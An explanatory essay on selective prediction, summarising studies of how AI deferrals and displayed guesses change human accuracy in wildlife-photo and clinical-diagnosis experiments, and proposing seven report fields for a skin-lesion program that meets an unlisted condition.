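In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested whether people who get no answer from an AI system decide as they would have without it, as developers often assume. They had 198 people look for animals in 80 photos from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. The AI had declined to answer and deferred to a person on every photo, and the researchers chose the photos so that its guess was right for half. For each photo, people saw a notice that the AI had deferred, its guess,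 both or neither.

People who saw neither the notice nor the AI's guess were right 58.4% of the time, and those who saw only the notice were right 61.9% of the time. Bondi and colleagues think the notice made people concentrate harder. Showing the guess lowered accuracy overall. When people saw only the guess, their accuracy rose 5.1 percentage points on photos the AI had right and fell 8.7 points on those it had wrong. The researchers don't expect the same pattern in every task.

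A newer paper, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), found a less welcome effect. In its experiment, 259 hospital clinicians read descriptions of real patients who were struggling to breathe. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, a chronic lung disease, any combination of these or none, and each disease had its own treatment. The clinicians judged three cases alone and six with an AI system. For half of them, chosen at random, the system hid its wrong predictions and showed "the model defers to you" instead. The table covers the decisions on which the AI's prediction was wrong, plus a few correct predictions that the researchers hid on purpose.

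| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the predictions eliminated the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. Clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the disease. They may also have paid more attention to the diseases for which the AI did show a prediction. All the clinicians had confirmed beforehand that a deferral implied nothing either way, so a disclaimer evidently wasn't enough.

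The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could explain part of the rise in missed treatments. The comparison between the two AI groups doesn't have this problem. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in their practice and by only 2 among those who had, but the study was too small to test that difference properly.

### Seven fields for an AI report

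Suppose a family doctor photographs a firm pink mark on a patient's shoulder, and it resembles none of the eight diagnoses from the 2019 challenge that the skin-lesion program covers. The report could begin with "No diagnosis. This program has not ruled out cancer." That warning belongs in the main text as well as in any summary box, which some readers may miss. *Creating genetic reports that are understood by nonspecialists* reports that 27% of participants who tested a redesigned genetic report didn't remember seeing the box titled "Your Result".

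The report should say why the input didn't fit, using a short fixed list of reasons such as "poor image", "between two diagnoses", "no match", "outside the task" and "reason unclear". Without a fixed list, some genetics laboratories have used ambiguous wording. *Quality assurance for next-generation sequencing diagnostics of rare neurological diseases* reports that 28 of 37 laboratories clearly stated how their finding related to the patient's symptoms. The rest used phrases such as "possible cause", "can explain" and "could be compatible", and a reader can't tell whether these mean different things.

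The reported strength of evidence has to account for the prior probability. Suppose 2% of the clinic's photos show conditions missing from the list, and half of those photos have novelty scores at least as high as this mark's, compared with 1% of the other photos. Among 10,000 photos, 100 of unlisted conditions and 98 of listed ones would score that high, so about half of the flags would be right. In a phone app for healthy people, where perhaps 0.1% of photos show unlisted conditions, only about 5% of the flags would be right.

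The app therefore shouldn't announce a possible unlisted condition on that score alone. A laboratory can leave a VUS off a report that has other findings, but someone who has submitted one photo needs a reply. It would be enough for the app to say that it can't classify the photo and to advise the person on when to see a doctor.

The report should list what the program checked and what it couldn't check, because the clinicians in Jabbour's experiment seem to have taken the lack of an answer as a "no". It should also name a person users can contact with questions, just as doctors interviewed for *Mapping the use of cardiovascular genetic services in pediatric clinical care* contacted the testing company when a genetic report was incomplete.

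The recommendation that a report state the next step has some of the best evidence behind it. Lay readers found the redesigned genetic reports clearer and better at conveying what to do next, although they didn't understand the risk figures any better.

The results from the animal photos suggest that the report should hold back the nearest known classes at first. Showing a guess gains 5.1 points when it is right and loses 8.7 when it is wrong, so it helps on average only if the guess is right more than 63% of the time. Every guess is wrong for an unlisted condition, so if half of the flagged photos show unlisted conditions, the guess can be right at most half of the time. The program could show the nearest classes after the doctor has recorded an opinion, which still lets the doctor reconsider if one of them is a cancer.

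The report should give the system version, the date, and the list of diagnoses the program knew. PRISM's false leads show how easily a comparison goes wrong when nobody knows exactly what the old result was.

Finally, the report should state what will trigger a re-examination. Izatt notes that British laboratories don't routinely review old classifications, and suggests that doctors consider asking again after three to five years, or sooner if new evidence appears. A program can re-examine stored photos whenever its list of diagnoses grows. If that produces many changes, the order of priority used in genetics works well here too: first the patients whose earlier diagnosis no longer stands, then those who had none and now have one. A clinician should read each notice before it goes out.

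Here is the report for the pink mark. The last column shows whether each field rests on evidence or on an analogy with genetics.

| Field | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for not fitting | No match: the photo is clear but resembles none of the eight diagnoses | Analogy with genes not yet linked to a disease |
| Strength of evidence | Moderate: about half of flags with this score are unlisted conditions | Analogy with VUS subclasses |
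| What was checked | Image quality, a second photo and similarity to the eight diagnoses. Not checked: how the mark feels, its history, any other condition | Evidence that readers misread silence, but none that this wording prevents it |
| Next step | Dermatologist to examine the mark within two weeks and ask about past injuries. Questions to the clinic's imaging lead | Evidence from lay readers of genetic reports |
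| Nearest known classes | Shown after the doctor records an opinion: basal cell carcinoma, dermatofibroma | Evidence from the animal photos; the delayed display is untested |
| System version | Version 3.2, eight diagnoses, 4 December 2026 | Evidence from the ClinVar comparison |
| Trigger for re-examination | A new diagnosis on the list, a biopsy result or a change in the mark; otherwise in one year | Analogy with British genetic reports |

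None of this evidence comes from doctors reading a novelty flag on a skin image. A hospital could test the report by randomly giving some doctors this version and others a bare "no diagnosis". The hospital should count missed cancers and unneeded biopsies separately, because a fall in one can offset a rise in the other in a single accuracy figure.
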